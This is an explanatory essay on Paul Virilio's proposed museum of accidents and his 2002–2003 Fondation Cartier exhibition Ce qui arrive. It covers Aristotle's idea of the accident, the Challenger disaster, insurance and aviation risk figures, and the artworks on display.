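# Paul Virilio's exhibition Ce qui arrive (2002–2003) and his proposal for a museum of accidents

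## What was the museum of accidents that Virilio proposed in 1986?

In 1986 Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and philosopher of technology, proposed a museum of accidents, which would exhibit failures and disasters as science museums exhibit achievements. Nobody has built the permanent museum he had in mind. The closest thing to it was *Ce qui arrive* ("what happens"), titled *Unknown Quantity* in English, an exhibition that the Fondation Cartier pour l'art contemporain, a private art foundation in Paris, held from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003. Virilio's case for the museum starts from the idea that whoever invents a machine also invents the way it fails, which he expressed in vocabulary taken from Aristotle.

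Virilio was a child in Nantes during the Second World War, when Allied bombers destroyed much of the city. "War was my university," he told the political scientist James Der Derian in an interview published in 1997. According to the European Graduate School's biographical page, *Paul Virilio*, he trained as an artist, worked on stained glass with Matisse, and became an architect without formal training in architecture. He taught at the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris, became its general director in 1975 and chairman of its board in 1989, and retired from teaching in 1998. His early books dealt with the German bunkers on the Atlantic coast and with speed, which he thought had a largely military history. According to the Fondation Cartier's *Paul Virilio*, he began working with the foundation in 1988.

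### Substance, accident and the specific accident

In Aristotle's philosophy, a substance is what a thing is in itself, and an accident is something that merely happens to be true of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an elephant, whose grey colour is an accident, while being an animal is part of its essence. Aristotle defines an accident in *Metaphysics* as what attaches to a thing "neither of necessity nor usually". His examples are a man who finds treasure while digging a hole for a plant, and another who is carried to Aegina by a storm while sailing somewhere else. Neither outcome follows from gardening or sailing, so an accident has no definite cause, only a chance one. This definition includes good luck as well as disaster. Virilio also includes both in principle, and complains that believers in steady progress leave no place for the beneficial mistake,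 but nearly all his examples are catastrophes.

Aristotle also uses the word in a second sense, for a property that belongs to a thing because of what it is but is not part of its essence. His example is that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles.

In *Pure War*, a book of conversations with the critic Sylvère Lotringer first published in 1983, Virilio (2008) says the old relation between substance and accident has reversed, so that "the accident is becoming necessary and substance relative and contingent." He argues that every technology brings about a specific accident. The inventors of the railway wanted to make something fast, and in doing so they also invented the derailment. Virilio repeated this idea for decades. The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* quotes a 1999 version that pairs the ship with the shipwreck and the plane with the plane crash. In *Paul Virilio, l'accident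 comme ressource immatérielle*, Richer (2021), a former student of Virilio, traces the idea to Virilio's first books, from 1976 on, and credits *L'Espace critique* (1984) with bringing architecture into it.

Virilio means that a derailment brings out something that was in the railway all along, and so the accident reveals the substance. He told Der Derian that he learned much more about technology from a ship that sinks than from one that floats. The claim can also be read more weakly, to mean only that no train could derail before there were trains, which is true almost by definition.

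Aristotle's second sense of "accident" suits this better than his first. A ship's hull can fill with water because of what a ship is, much as a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees because of what a triangle is. The wreck of a particular ship on a particular night is still an accident in the first sense. Virilio does not separate the two senses. His 1986 essay, for example, calls the accident "unusual and yet inevitable."

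### The integral accident

A specific accident happens in one place. In Oliveira and Virilio's interview *The Silence of the Lambs* (1996), Virilio points out that when a train derailed in Paris or Berlin, the catastrophe stayed there. Networks that work at the speed of light make possible another kind of accident, which happens to the whole world at once.

He came to call this the integral accident. He defined it in *The Museum of Accidents* (Virilio, 2006, a reprint), a text for the 2002 exhibition catalogue that has the same title as the 1986 essay. There he describes an accident on a planetary scale that takes in "a whole host of incidents and disasters in a chain reaction". His examples do not always have both the worldwide reach and the chain of failures. He calls the Chernobyl disaster emblematic, but its fallout spread over days and it did not set off other disasters around the world.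 The Wall Street crash of 1987, in which computers sold shares automatically, fits the definition better, though Virilio conceded to Der Derian that even this analogy was insufficient.

In *Virilio and Total Thought*, Cubitt (2020) describes how Virilio's later writing combines accidents he had treated separately, from the train wreck to the atomic and genetic "bombs", into a single catastrophe. Cubitt suggests that the word "integral" may come partly from the theorist Guy Debord's 1988 phrase "integrated spectacle". The term does not appear in the 1986 essay. Virilio first designed his museum for derailments and exploding rockets, and added the planetary accident later.

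### The 1986 essay

Virilio wrote the essay for the March 1986 opening of the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, the large science museum at La Villette in north-east Paris. The magazine *Art Press* printed it that April in issue 102. Yvonne Lawrence's English translation, *The Museum of Accidents* (1989), appeared in the Canadian journal *Public*.

In *The Museum of Accidents*, Virilio begins by pairing technologies with their accidents: vessel and shipwreck, locomotive and derailment, electricity and electrocution. Each period of technical development has its own accidents, which show the reach of its scientific thought like a photographic negative. The designer of a civilian machine cares about the machine and regards its failure as a nuisance, whereas the designer of a weapon wants the disaster and treats the gun or tank itself as a burden, to be made lighter while the destruction is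 made greater. Virilio argues that anyone who acquires a tool also acquires a danger, and that those who hide the danger eventually destroy public confidence in science.

Virilio accuses science museums of positivism, by which he means a "lyrical illusion of progress" that masks whatever is negative. This matters more to him than whether a museum keeps old machines in a gallery, like the Arts et Métiers in Paris, or stages experiments, like the Palais de la Découverte. He finds La Villette an odd place for such an illusion, because the site had been "the theatre of a monumental error in programming". He presumably meant the modern slaughterhouse that the French state built there at great expense in the 1960s and closed in 1974. His accusation is sweeping, and he names no exhibit that conceals a failure.

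His remedy is to change what the museum presents as proof. He refers to the view that a science advances by trying to refute its own hypotheses, which is Karl Popper's, though Virilio doesn't name him. Virilio thinks self-criticism among scientists is not enough, and he wants the public to see "proof by failure, exemplary refutation, and not solely by spectacular success".

The plan depends on a pun on the French verb *exposer*, which means both to put on display and to leave open to danger. Virilio writes that "exposing the accident in order not to be exposed to it" is already the main function of the simulators on which engineers test their machines, and the museum should work the same way. In a flight simulator, for example, the instructor cuts an engine at take-off, the pilot sees the failure as a moving image and a set of instrument readings, and nobody is hurt. Virilio hoped that such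 practice would familiarise engineers and scientists with the unusual, because routine makes them trust their equipment too much. He wanted ordinary spectators to become vigilant too. He was less settled about the museum's name, denying that he wanted an "Anti-Museum" but referring a few paragraphs later to "our 'anti-museum' of accident simulation".

Virilio also uses simulators to answer Aristotle, who held that there could be no science of accidents. Aristotle argued that a science deals with what happens always or for the most part, because nothing else can be learned or taught. In his examples, honey-water helps a patient with a fever for the most part, while wintry weather at the height of summer is an accident. He also mentions a builder whose finished house may turn out pleasant for some people and hurtful for others, although the science of building aims at neither. Virilio's whole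 thesis amounts to denying that makers can disown the hurtful part. He says the new image simulators constitute the "science" of accidents that Aristotle thought impossible, since they gradually reveal failures that nobody could previously imagine.

This does not refute Aristotle, because a simulator cannot reproduce the one-off coincidence he had in mind. It repeats a type of failure with a known cause, and Aristotle would have readily accepted that a science could study such failures. Virilio could fairly have made the smaller claim that many events people attribute to chance have causes an engineer can study and teach.

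### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Virilio's essay was published before the presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, reported that June. He blamed NASA's complacency and its "derisory estimation of the probable risks". The agency had joined a sophisticated orbiter to an enormous tank of liquid hydrogen and two boosters that he considered little different from the V2 rockets of the Second World War. He thought the real accident was that the shuttle ever left the ground. His charge about risk held up well, but the comparison with the V2 is a bad one, because the V2 burned liquid fuel and the shuttle's boosters burned solid fuel.

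The figures came from the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Past launches did not support that rate, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. With special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the day could reach 1 in 1,000.

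If every flight carries the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Challenger's last mission was the 25th of the shuttle programme. The chance of a loss by then was about 22 percent with the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, and about 1 in 4,000 with the managers' figure. After 100 flights, the engineers' figure gives 63 percent. "Unusual and yet inevitable" is probably most defensible if it means that a disaster unlikely on any one flight becomes likely over enough flights. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, the second in February 2003, while *Ce qui arrive* was open in Paris. The calculation also gives "proof by failure" a definite sense, since one explosion made the managers' estimate very hard to believe, though it could not strictly refute it.

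Feynman's account gives less support to Virilio's faith in simulation. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the boosters, and officials treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe too. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of a radius deep. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers never meant the beam to crack. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, which in effect simulated the accident, and people there took comfort from the result. But the model was a curve fitted to scattered data, and erosion twice as deep as predicted was well within the scatter.

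### The rules for display

For Virilio, the real exhibition of science and technology at the end of the twentieth century was this explosion, live before hundreds of millions of viewers, and the showcases at La Villette could not compete. He exaggerated the live audience. The big American networks had already left the launch, and most people saw a recording. But if an explosion is the model exhibit, a museum needs some way of showing one, and Virilio calls for a new museography, meaning a new craft of presenting things in a museum. His rules are mostly prohibitions:

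- No wreckage. An accident is a process, a release of energy over time, and the relics of destroyed objects cannot convey it.
- Nothing to stimulate morbid curiosity. A museum that blackened its burnt-out machines for effect would be like a beggar who exaggerates his sores to win pity, and would encourage a new romanticism of technological ruins.
- No industrial products, old or new, and no photographs or graphic works on the walls.
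- The museum shows only what is exploding or decomposing, with the help of high-speed close-up film and computer-generated images.
- Time takes the place of space. Visitors no longer file past galleries, and "events" replace the exhibition halls.

In his notes, Virilio calls Sacha Ketoff's exhibition *Air Crash* (Galerie Lacloche, 1978) a precursor, and he cites the exhibition *Les Immatériaux* (Centre Pompidou, 1985) when he rejects right-angled rooms.

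Under these rules, the museum would be close to a cinema. It would suit a fireball or a collapsing tower much better than the causes of the Challenger disaster. The shuttle's seals wore away over many flights while officials kept approving launches, and a high-speed camera could not film the officials' lowered standard of proof. Virilio does not discuss such slow failures, and the essay contains no floor plan, budget or list of exhibits.

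It is unclear how literally Virilio meant the proposal. The cultural theorist Steve Redhead, who edited a reader of Virilio's work, reports as hearsay that Virilio planned such a museum first in Japan, in the 1980s, and then in other countries, but he names no site or partner. A European Graduate School biography from Virilio's lifetime lists building a first "Museum of the Accident" among his current projects. But Fabbri's obituary, *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, groups the museum with a University of Disaster and a Ministry of Temporal Planning, and calls the anger that these proposals provoked "deliberately and ironically calculated".

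The end of the essay favours Fabbri's reading. After five pages asking for a new kind of museum, Virilio writes that "the 'museum of accidents' already exists, I've seen it: it is the TV." On 18 February 1986 the television news had shown the demolition of a large building in a Paris suburb, which came down in eight seconds and left 70,000 tons of rubble. A planned demolition is hardly an accident, even in Virilio's broad sense of the word, but the broadcast met most of his rules for display because viewers watched the collapse itself unfold.

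## Why did Virilio think that exhibiting accidents would help prevent them?

By 2002 Virilio was calling television a "museum of horrors", and he wanted the exhibition at the Fondation Cartier to counter it. He gave his reasons in two short texts for the catalogue, the foreword to *Unknown Quantity* and an essay that reused the title "The Museum of Accidents". Virilio argues by quotation and wordplay more than step by step, but his reasoning comes to this:

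1. Industry mass-produces machines, so it also mass-produces their accidents.
2. Speed and live communication make accidents more frequent and more global.
3. People notice a machine only when it fails. Once disasters become routine, people will stop noticing them too.
4. The media blind the public to accidents, by showing too many in the West and by concealing them in the Soviet Union.
5. The living owe future generations a warning.

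He concludes that a museum should exhibit accidents now, at a "critical distance" from the excesses of the news.

### Mass-produced accidents

According to Virilio, the declared aim of the Industrial Revolution was to produce standardised objects repeatedly, and so the twentieth century "swamped us with mass-produced accidents". He lists the Titanic, the 1976 chemical accident at Seveso in Italy, Chernobyl, and the 2001 explosion of a chemical plant in Toulouse.

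Most of these look like single disasters rather than a series, but Chernobyl fits his claim well. The reactor was one of a standard Soviet type, and the others had the same flaw in their control rods, which could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. Machines built to a standard design share its defects, but Virilio leaves out that engineers can also apply the same repair to all of them. After 1986, they modified the rods in the other reactors of this type.

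### The insurers' figure

Virilio supports his claim that accidents are a growing threat by citing the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which publishes a yearly survey of disasters called *sigma*. He quotes its analysts, from *Le Monde* of 24 February 2001, as finding that the 1990s trend had reversed and that man-made damage now stood at 70 percent.

That date is almost certainly a slip for 2002. Nearly the same sentence appears in *Natural catastrophes and man-made disasters in 2001* (Zanetti, Enz and Schaad, 2002), a survey completed in January 2002. The survey for 2000 would have given him roughly the opposite result. Insurance Times reported that natural catastrophes caused £5 billion of that year's £7.3 billion in insured losses.

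The 70 percent is correct for 2001, but one event produced it. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $19 billion in property damage and interrupted business. The survey's totals, in billions of dollars at 2001 prices, give these shares:

| Insured losses | Natural | Man-made | Man-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10.0 | 24.4 | 71% |
| 2001 without 11 September | 10.0 | 5.4 | 35% |
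| Yearly average, 1987–2001 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 29% |

Virilio mistook one exceptional year for a trend. Swissinfo's *Record losses for property insurers in 2001* pointed out at the time that natural disasters usually account for the larger part of the losses. Virilio also wrote that Swiss Re counted only disasters costing more than $35 million, but the survey also included any that left at least 20 people dead or missing. The year looks quite different when measured by deaths, since earthquakes caused about half of the 33,000 deaths in 2001.

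Some of Swiss Re's other findings would have supported his argument better. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that man-made disasters killed 9,600 people in 2000, clearly more than the average for the previous decade, and that two-thirds of them died in transport accidents. Losses from the "love bug" computer virus passed $1 billion that year. In 2001 the Code Red worm cost $2.6 billion, slightly more than a drought in Iran. People wrote both programs on purpose, but the programs spread through computer networks across the world, so they are much closer to what Virilio meant by a global accident than anything in the 70 percent.

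Zanetti and colleagues find that losses have grown since 1970. They attribute the growth to denser populations, more insured property in exposed places, and greater concentrations of valuable things, and do not list speed as a cause.

This bears out two criticisms that the sociologist Steve Matthewman made in *Accidentology* (2013), an article in the journal *Cultural Politics*. Matthewman credits Virilio with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten highly connected societies, and uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as his test case. But he objects that Virilio makes suggestions where he should give evidence, and that he analyses speed without considering wealth. The insurers' figure illustrates the first fault, because Virilio could have checked it. The second applies because where people put their wealth seems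 to explain much of the growth in insured losses. Virilio does not ignore money altogether, since he blames competition between television channels for turning catastrophes into scoops.

### Whether crashes become more likely

Virilio tends not to distinguish the claim that "the invention of the aeroplane was the invention of the plane crash" from the separate claim that plane crashes are becoming more likely. Aviation has good enough records to test the second claim. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated the risk of death for passengers on commercial flights worldwide. MIT News reported his figures up to 2017 and, in a later article, those for 2018 to 2022.

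| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk in the last period was about one thirty-ninth of the risk in the first. It fell throughout the time Virilio was writing about accidents, and by more than two-thirds between the decade of his 1986 essay and the decade of the exhibition.

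Planes still crash because there are so many flights. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, and 394 deaths on board, more than three-quarters of them in two crashes. The death toll was about twice the 2021–2025 average, but fatal accidents have become rarer over the longer term, from one in every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. At the more recent rate, we should expect about seven fatal accidents in a year with 38.7 million flights, and the chance of a year with none is roughly 1 in 1,000. So Virilio is right that there will be crashes, but flying is not getting more dangerous.

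Virilio could reply that he was more concerned with the integral accident, which spreads through a whole system. Years later, in an interview with Caroline Dumoucel for *Vice*, he said that inventing the plane meant inventing the breakdown as well as the crash, and gave the example of volcanic ash, which can stop even a very fast plane from flying. The figures for individual flights don't measure that kind of failure. But failures of whole systems are too rare and varied to have a reliable rate, so he had no statistical grounds for saying that they were increasing either.

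### Valéry on what people notice

Virilio took his account of attention from Paul Valéry (1871–1945), a French poet who filled notebooks with observations about the mind. Valéry noticed that people tend to stop being aware of an instrument as its operation becomes automatic, and he concluded that "consciousness now exists only for accidents." For example, a driver rarely thinks about the brakes until they fail.

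Virilio adds that if accidents come in series too, they may also become automatic, and then nothing will be left to catch anyone's attention. He calls the result *philanoia*, a love of madness, in which people would delight in the consequences of their inventions rather than merely overlook them.

Virilio also took from Valéry's notebooks a definition of the accident as the appearance of a quality that another quality had masked. This definition fits his argument better than anything in Aristotle. The foreword attributes the sentence "the accident reveals the substance" to Aristotle, but Aristotle does not mention revealing anything when he defines the accident in the *Metaphysics*.

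The idea that people get used to frequent disasters is plausible. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and most of these deaths get little notice outside the places where they happen, whereas one airliner crash can be in the news worldwide for days. But rare events attract more attention, so a crash may well become more conspicuous as flying gets safer. The disasters that worried Virilio most, such as Chernobyl, are among those that people remember best. People would stop noticing disasters on that scale only if such disasters became common, and he had not shown that they were.

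### Overexposure and concealment

Virilio thought Soviet and Western media had hidden accidents in opposite ways. Until Chernobyl, Soviet media left them out, except for natural catastrophes too large to ignore. Western television repeats them until viewers no longer take them in. He calls this "censorship by illumination", or overexposure, as when too much light ruins a photograph. His examples include the televised deaths of a Colombian girl trapped in mud and of a boy shot beside his father.

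Virilio is wrong to say that the outcome is identical in both systems. Viewers who are tired of footage of a disaster still know that it happened and can ask questions about it, while someone living near a concealed accident may not know to leave. His own best example of concealment comes from France, not from the kind of system he associates with it. In the foreword he complains that French officials hid the contamination of eastern France after Chernobyl, and that the damage came out sixteen years too late. One official response in 1986 was that anything detected would be "a purely scientific problem".

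He is also unsure what overexposure does to people. In the foreword he says it makes them indifferent. In the catalogue essay he argues that television synchronises their emotions, so that whole continents react together like the chorus in a Greek tragedy, and that this prepares the way for intolerance and revenge. These two conditions would seem to call for different exhibitions, one to stir people up and the other to calm them down. Possibly Virilio thought that both leave no room for understanding. Dawes (2020), in *Paul Virilio and Media Theory*, describes his broader worry that real-time media favour instant emotional responses over reflection, and quotes his remedy, "revelation not revolution".

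The best argument for the critical distance Virilio wanted is probably that a museum can slow people down. But putting something in a museum can also make it seem harmless, as he knew. He mocked the Caen Memorial, a peace museum in Normandy, for deciding to import a hydrogen bomb from the United States as a symbolic object. He wrote that if the contamination was "a purely scientific problem", then perhaps the bomb was a purely cultural one.

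### Hans Jonas and the duty to warn

In the foreword, Virilio says that the "principle of responsibility to future generations" requires us to expose accidents now. The phrase echoes the title of Hans Jonas's 1979 book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, though Virilio doesn't name the philosopher there. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, sums up the book's principle as a duty to act so that the effects of our behaviour are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth. When Dumoucel suggested that Virilio must agree with Jonas's call for a radical change in ethics, Virilio said that he did.

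Jonas held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, and that a prophecy of doom therefore deserves more attention than a prophecy of bliss. He recommended a "heuristics of fear". As the Claremont Review of Books explains it, people should use forecasting to picture vividly what a proposed technology would do in practice, and they should train themselves to be moved by the thought of what might happen to future generations, so that the forecasts become more than a curiosity. Jonas's argument gives Virilio a better reason for a museum than he states himself, because a film might move people, while a table of probabilities seldom does.

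But Jonas's rule is about risks to humanity, and a derailment is not one. The rule supports a warning about the integral accident, which no museum can show on film because it has not happened yet. It gives much less support to a collection of train wrecks and collapsed buildings.

In 2002, the technologies that worried Virilio most were nuclear power, genetic engineering and information technology. He singled out genetic engineering when he wrote of "voluntary blindness" to the consequences of our inventions. He thought it carried the risk of a "knowledge accident", a disaster that damages what people know and how they think rather than a machine or a landscape. He suspected that information technology was already a sign of such an accident, and he asked readers to imagine how digitally altering live images would affect the testimony of people who had witnessed history. In *Inventing the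 Shipwreck*, Zachary Loeb later applied Virilio's question to newer products, asking what future accidents people overlook amid the excited talk about AI, the metaverse and crypto.

Virilio rejected the charge that he was frightening people. According to ArtsJournal's *The Accidents Waiting To Happen*, a summary of a press report on the exhibition, the museum's purpose was not to "spread fear" but to confront what was no longer a chance event. In the catalogue essay, he calls for precaution and careful analysis, and distinguishes his concern with catastrophe from the "millenarian" kind, which awaits the end of the world. "I am not a prophet of doom," he told the journalist Philippe Petit in a 1996 conversation quoted by Loeb. He said he painted a dark picture because few others were willing to. This position is somewhat at odds with his debt to Jonas, who thought fear was useful, although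 Jonas meant deliberately cultivated fear, not panic.

### From the gallery to the drawing board

Even if Virilio is right about all of this, it is unclear why any machine would be safer because a visitor had watched a film of an explosion at a critical distance. Virilio calls the proposed museum a "laboratory of cataclysms" and the exhibition a homage to "preventive understanding", but he does not say in either text who would learn what, or how the lesson would reach a designer. In 1986 he had at least named engineers and their simulators. In 2002 he mentions that some car companies carry out more than 400 crash tests a year, a very clear example of exposing an accident in order to avoid it. He then objects that television still reports road deaths, without asking how many deaths the tests had prevented.

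Elsewhere, Virilio gave examples of accidents that led to safer engineering. Featherstone, in *Speed and Violence*, quotes him on the railway block system, which divides a line into sections and admits one train at a time to each, and on the SOS signal, which he connected with the Titanic. The SOS example is wrong because an international conference had adopted the signal in 1906, and the Titanic's own operators sent it. The sinking did lead governments to agree on rules for lifeboats and constant radio watch. In both cases, the people who learned from the accidents were engineers, inspectors and legislators, and they needed to know the causes.

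Aviation works in much the same way. Investigators establish why an aircraft crashed and publish recommendations that manufacturers, airlines and airports can act on. IATA reports that rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones, and it asks airports to check for them. The record of accident reporting gives good support to Virilio's hostility to concealment. For investigations begun between 2019 and 2023, states completed only 63 percent of the accident reports due in line with their international obligations, and in Africa the figure was 19 percent. Some reports never became public. IATA has responded by collecting the safety recommendations from final reports in a single database, which would be more useful to an engineer as a museum of accidents than any film.

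A gallery might still change how ordinary people behave, but Jillian Smith doubts it. Her *Tolerating the Intolerable, Enduring the Unendurable* (2008) compares Virilio's project with films shown to learner drivers in American schools. *Signal 30* (1959) and *Mechanized Death* (1961) showed real, often mutilated victims of road accidents, on the theory that shocking students would prevent accidents. Smith argues that the films overwhelmed viewers instead of making them reason about driving, and that the accident on screen is never the one the student will face. She is just as sceptical of Virilio's critical distance, which she thinks keeps the viewer safely apart from the accident. Her argument is about perception, and she does not compare the crash rates of students who did and did not see the films. A more promising method among her examples is the driving simulator, which some schools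 had from 1953. It showed film of the road and recorded whether each student reacted correctly, so the teacher could correct mistakes, which a gallery cannot do.

Finally, an exhibition could help prevent accidents through politics, if visitors came to distrust a technology and pressed governments to restrict it. Virilio told Dumoucel that what to do about technology was a question for political, economic and environmental development, not for individuals. In the same interview he rejected the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should act against a serious risk before they have full proof of it, even though many people trace that principle to Jonas. He called it a mask for the propaganda of progress, arguing that at the highest level of risk there are no "measures of caution" to take.

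If so, the only way to prevent the largest accidents is not to build the machines. Virilio came close to this position on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where he sided with critics who asked what gave physicists the right to risk creating a black hole. The collider has been colliding particles since 2009 without harming anyone outside it. Physicists had argued beforehand that cosmic rays produce more energetic collisions in nature all the time, and a museum would have needed to present that argument along with the warning. The Fondation Cartier's *Unknown Quantity* page describes a more modest aim for the exhibition, to open a discussion on the accident and its impact on the world.

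## What did visitors to Ce qui arrive see?

The exhibition occupied the ground floor and the floor below it in the Fondation Cartier's glass building, designed by Jean Nouvel, at 261 boulevard Raspail. Virilio, who had already worked on several exhibitions for the foundation, conceived this one, and Leanne Sacramone curated it. Virilio's foreword presents it as a successor to *La Vitesse*, the 1991 exhibition on speed. *Ce qui arrive* offered a selection of documents and of works by contemporary artists, most of whom lived in New York. The Fondation Cartier stated that it did not intend a complete history of accidents or a survey of the many ways they appear in art.

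The French verb *arriver* means both to happen and to arrive, so *Ce qui arrive* can mean "what happens" or "what is coming". The first is also the literal meaning of "accident", which comes from the Latin *accidere*, to befall, and ultimately from *cadere*, to fall. The English title, *Unknown Quantity*, is a phrase that appears in the catalogue in a passage about Chernobyl. It does not translate the French title, and the artist Joseph Nechvatal called it inexplicable in his *Review of Paul Virilio's "Ce qui arrive"*.

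The catalogue is easily confused with *Ce qui arrive* (Virilio, 2002), a 108-page book that Virilio published with Galilée in the same year and that came out in English as *Ground Zero*. Datacide's *Say Fear Is a Man's Best Friend* gives the exhibition's opening date as 11 September 2002 instead of 29 November. The mistake may come from the foreword, where Virilio says that the exhibition opens around the first anniversary of the attacks on New York. The reviewer, who counted 16 artists, seems to have relied on the exhibition's website and remarked that there was no need to go to Paris.

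### The ground floor

The largest work upstairs was *La Chute* ("the fall"), by the American architect Lebbeus Woods with Alexis Rochas. Woods was known for drawings of imaginary buildings, many for cities damaged by war or earthquakes. He filled the room with 900 thin aluminium rods, bent in different directions, to trace how pieces of the Fondation Cartier might fall if the building collapsed, whether from a fault in the design or construction, a bomb, or something nobody had foreseen.

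Sven Sterken's review, also titled *Ce qui arrive*, explains the idea behind it. Woods held that a building falls through an interaction between forces and the potential energy stored in every structure. Builders store that energy when they lift the materials into place. A beam falling 20 metres, for example, would hit the ground at about 70 kilometres an hour if nothing got in its way. In a real collapse the pieces strike one another and change course, which is presumably why Woods bent the rods.

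This illustrates Virilio's claim that the accident reveals the substance well, because the energy that would destroy the building is present the whole time it stands. It also fits his description of an accident as a release of energy over time, although the rods stood still and visitors had to imagine the movement. The building was an apt choice too, since, according to Sterken, subsidence had forced the foundation to close for a long period a few years earlier.

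*La Chute* was one of several installations in which Woods moved from drawing on paper to something like drawing in space. Architectural Record's *With flowing tubes of steel, Lebbeus Woods captures moments of flux* (2003) describes another, at the Cooper Union in New York in 2002, where streams of wires and batons collided in mid-air. Taj (2005), reviewing Woods's book about the two works, admired the paradox of many rods "rising to depict a fall". Woods rebuilt *La Chute* in October 2003 at SCI-Arc, an architecture school in Los Angeles. ArchDaily reports that he and student volunteers drilled 1,400 steel rods into the concrete floor in one night.

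*MoMA and Airplane Parts*, a huge mass of aircraft parts by the American sculptor Nancy Rubins, hung on the right-hand side of the ground floor. She had made the first version in 1995 for the Museum of Modern Art in New York and adapted it for Paris. The foundation said that the two works evoked suspension and falling. Rubins's sculpture looked like the aftermath of a crash, though its parts came from discarded planes rather than a crash. It came very close to the wreckage that Virilio had ruled out in his 1986 plan for the museum.

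Reviewers disagree about what visitors heard in the same space. Sterken says that the American sound artist Stephen Vitiello amplified the hum of the fluorescent ceiling lights. Vitiello also connected a large flash lamp with very sensitive light sensors to the audio circuit. When a visitor took a flash photograph, the lamp went off too, and its discharge caused a burst of interference. Nechvatal instead describes the piece as a version of Vitiello's World Trade Center recordings and compares it to a funeral drone.

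Sterken's account is probably the better guide to the equipment in the room because it is so specific. Nechvatal may have recognised a related method. Vitiello made the earlier recordings in the towers in August and September 1999. The Centre Pompidou catalogues one of them as *Part 4 (Photocell)*, named after a device that turns light into an electrical signal. If Sterken is right, the work in this room was the most likely to surprise visitors, since they could set it off without meaning to.

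### September 11 on the lower floor

According to ZKM, the centre for art and media in Karlsruhe, Virilio broke off work on a book called *L'Accident intégral* after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to prepare the exhibition. He included the attacks among accidents because, he writes in the foreword, using ordinary airliners to destroy buildings sets up "a fatal confusion between the attack and the accident". He calls the result a "deliberate accident". A fully fuelled airliner could always have worked as a bomb, and this is the sort of hidden property that he thought accidents reveal, although the attack was not unexpected to the men who planned it.

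Coming downstairs, visitors first saw a large projection of the smoking ruins, filmed by Tony Oursler, an American video artist with a studio near the towers. Jonas Mekas, a veteran of New York's experimental cinema, had also filmed that morning. He alternated between a shot of the burning towers, with cries for help and fire engines on the soundtrack, and a sepia photograph of a little girl.

Moira Tierney's *American Dreams #3* (2001) showed people fleeing Manhattan across the Brooklyn Bridge. Nechvatal says she filmed from a roof in Brooklyn. She used what she had at home, including old black-and-white film, Super 8 and a worn videotape. Sterken thought these materials made the scenes look like distant history, or even fiction, in sharp contrast to the familiar footage of the planes hitting the towers.

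Wolfgang Staehle's *2001* came from a webcam that sent a wide view of the Manhattan skyline to a gallery every five seconds throughout September 2001. He had set it up for another purpose, and it was already running when the planes struck. In Paris he showed a selection covering 24 hours, which at that rate would come to 17,280 pictures. An airliner flying at 200 metres a second travels a kilometre between pictures, so the sequence loses much of the attack's suddenness. Sterken found the result static and almost serene.

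Of all the works about the attacks, Staehle's has the most to do with accidents in Aristotle's sense. Like the gardener who finds treasure, Staehle was doing something else when he recorded the catastrophe. He had pointed a camera at a view in which very little usually happened.

### Tests, demolitions and crashes

Other films on the lower floor dealt with older events, several of which were also not accidents in the ordinary sense. *Crossroads*, by the American filmmaker Bruce Conner, shows a 1946 atomic test at Bikini atoll from 27 viewpoints. The bomb worked as intended, which fits Virilio's remark that the designer of a weapon wants the disaster. Conner's *A Movie* cuts footage of steam locomotives and car crashes into a chase from a western, so that one kind of speed seems to run into another.

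The Armenian filmmaker Artavazd Pelechian contributed a long, very fast montage from the early history of flight and space travel, showing imploding rockets, crashing experimental planes and tests that ended unpredictably. It comes closest to what Virilio meant by "proof by failure", because test pilots and rocket engineers learn from things that go wrong. Sterken thought the film could perversely reassure viewers that heroes at a safe distance were keeping progress going, even as it showed how little control people had over their machines.

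Dominic Angerame's *In the Course of Human Events* (1997), shot on black-and-white 16 mm film, shows the demolition of San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway after the 1989 earthquake. The earthquake was an accident in Virilio's broad sense, but the demolition was planned, like the one he had admired on television in 1986.

*Middlemen*, a silent video by the Dutch artist Aernout Mik, uses actors to stage the aftermath of a crash on the stock exchange. Stockbrokers sit dejectedly among overturned filing cabinets, bulky monitors and heaps of paper. Virilio had used the Wall Street crash of 1987 as an example of an accident that spreads through a network, and *Middlemen* was the only work in the show that took up this idea directly. A financial crash leaves little for a camera to record, so Mik showed the people afterwards.

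In *L'usage du monde*, René Viau (2003) also mentions work by the American filmmaker Peter Hutton and a disquieting treatment of a firework display in Shanghai by the Chinese artist Cai Guo-Qiang.

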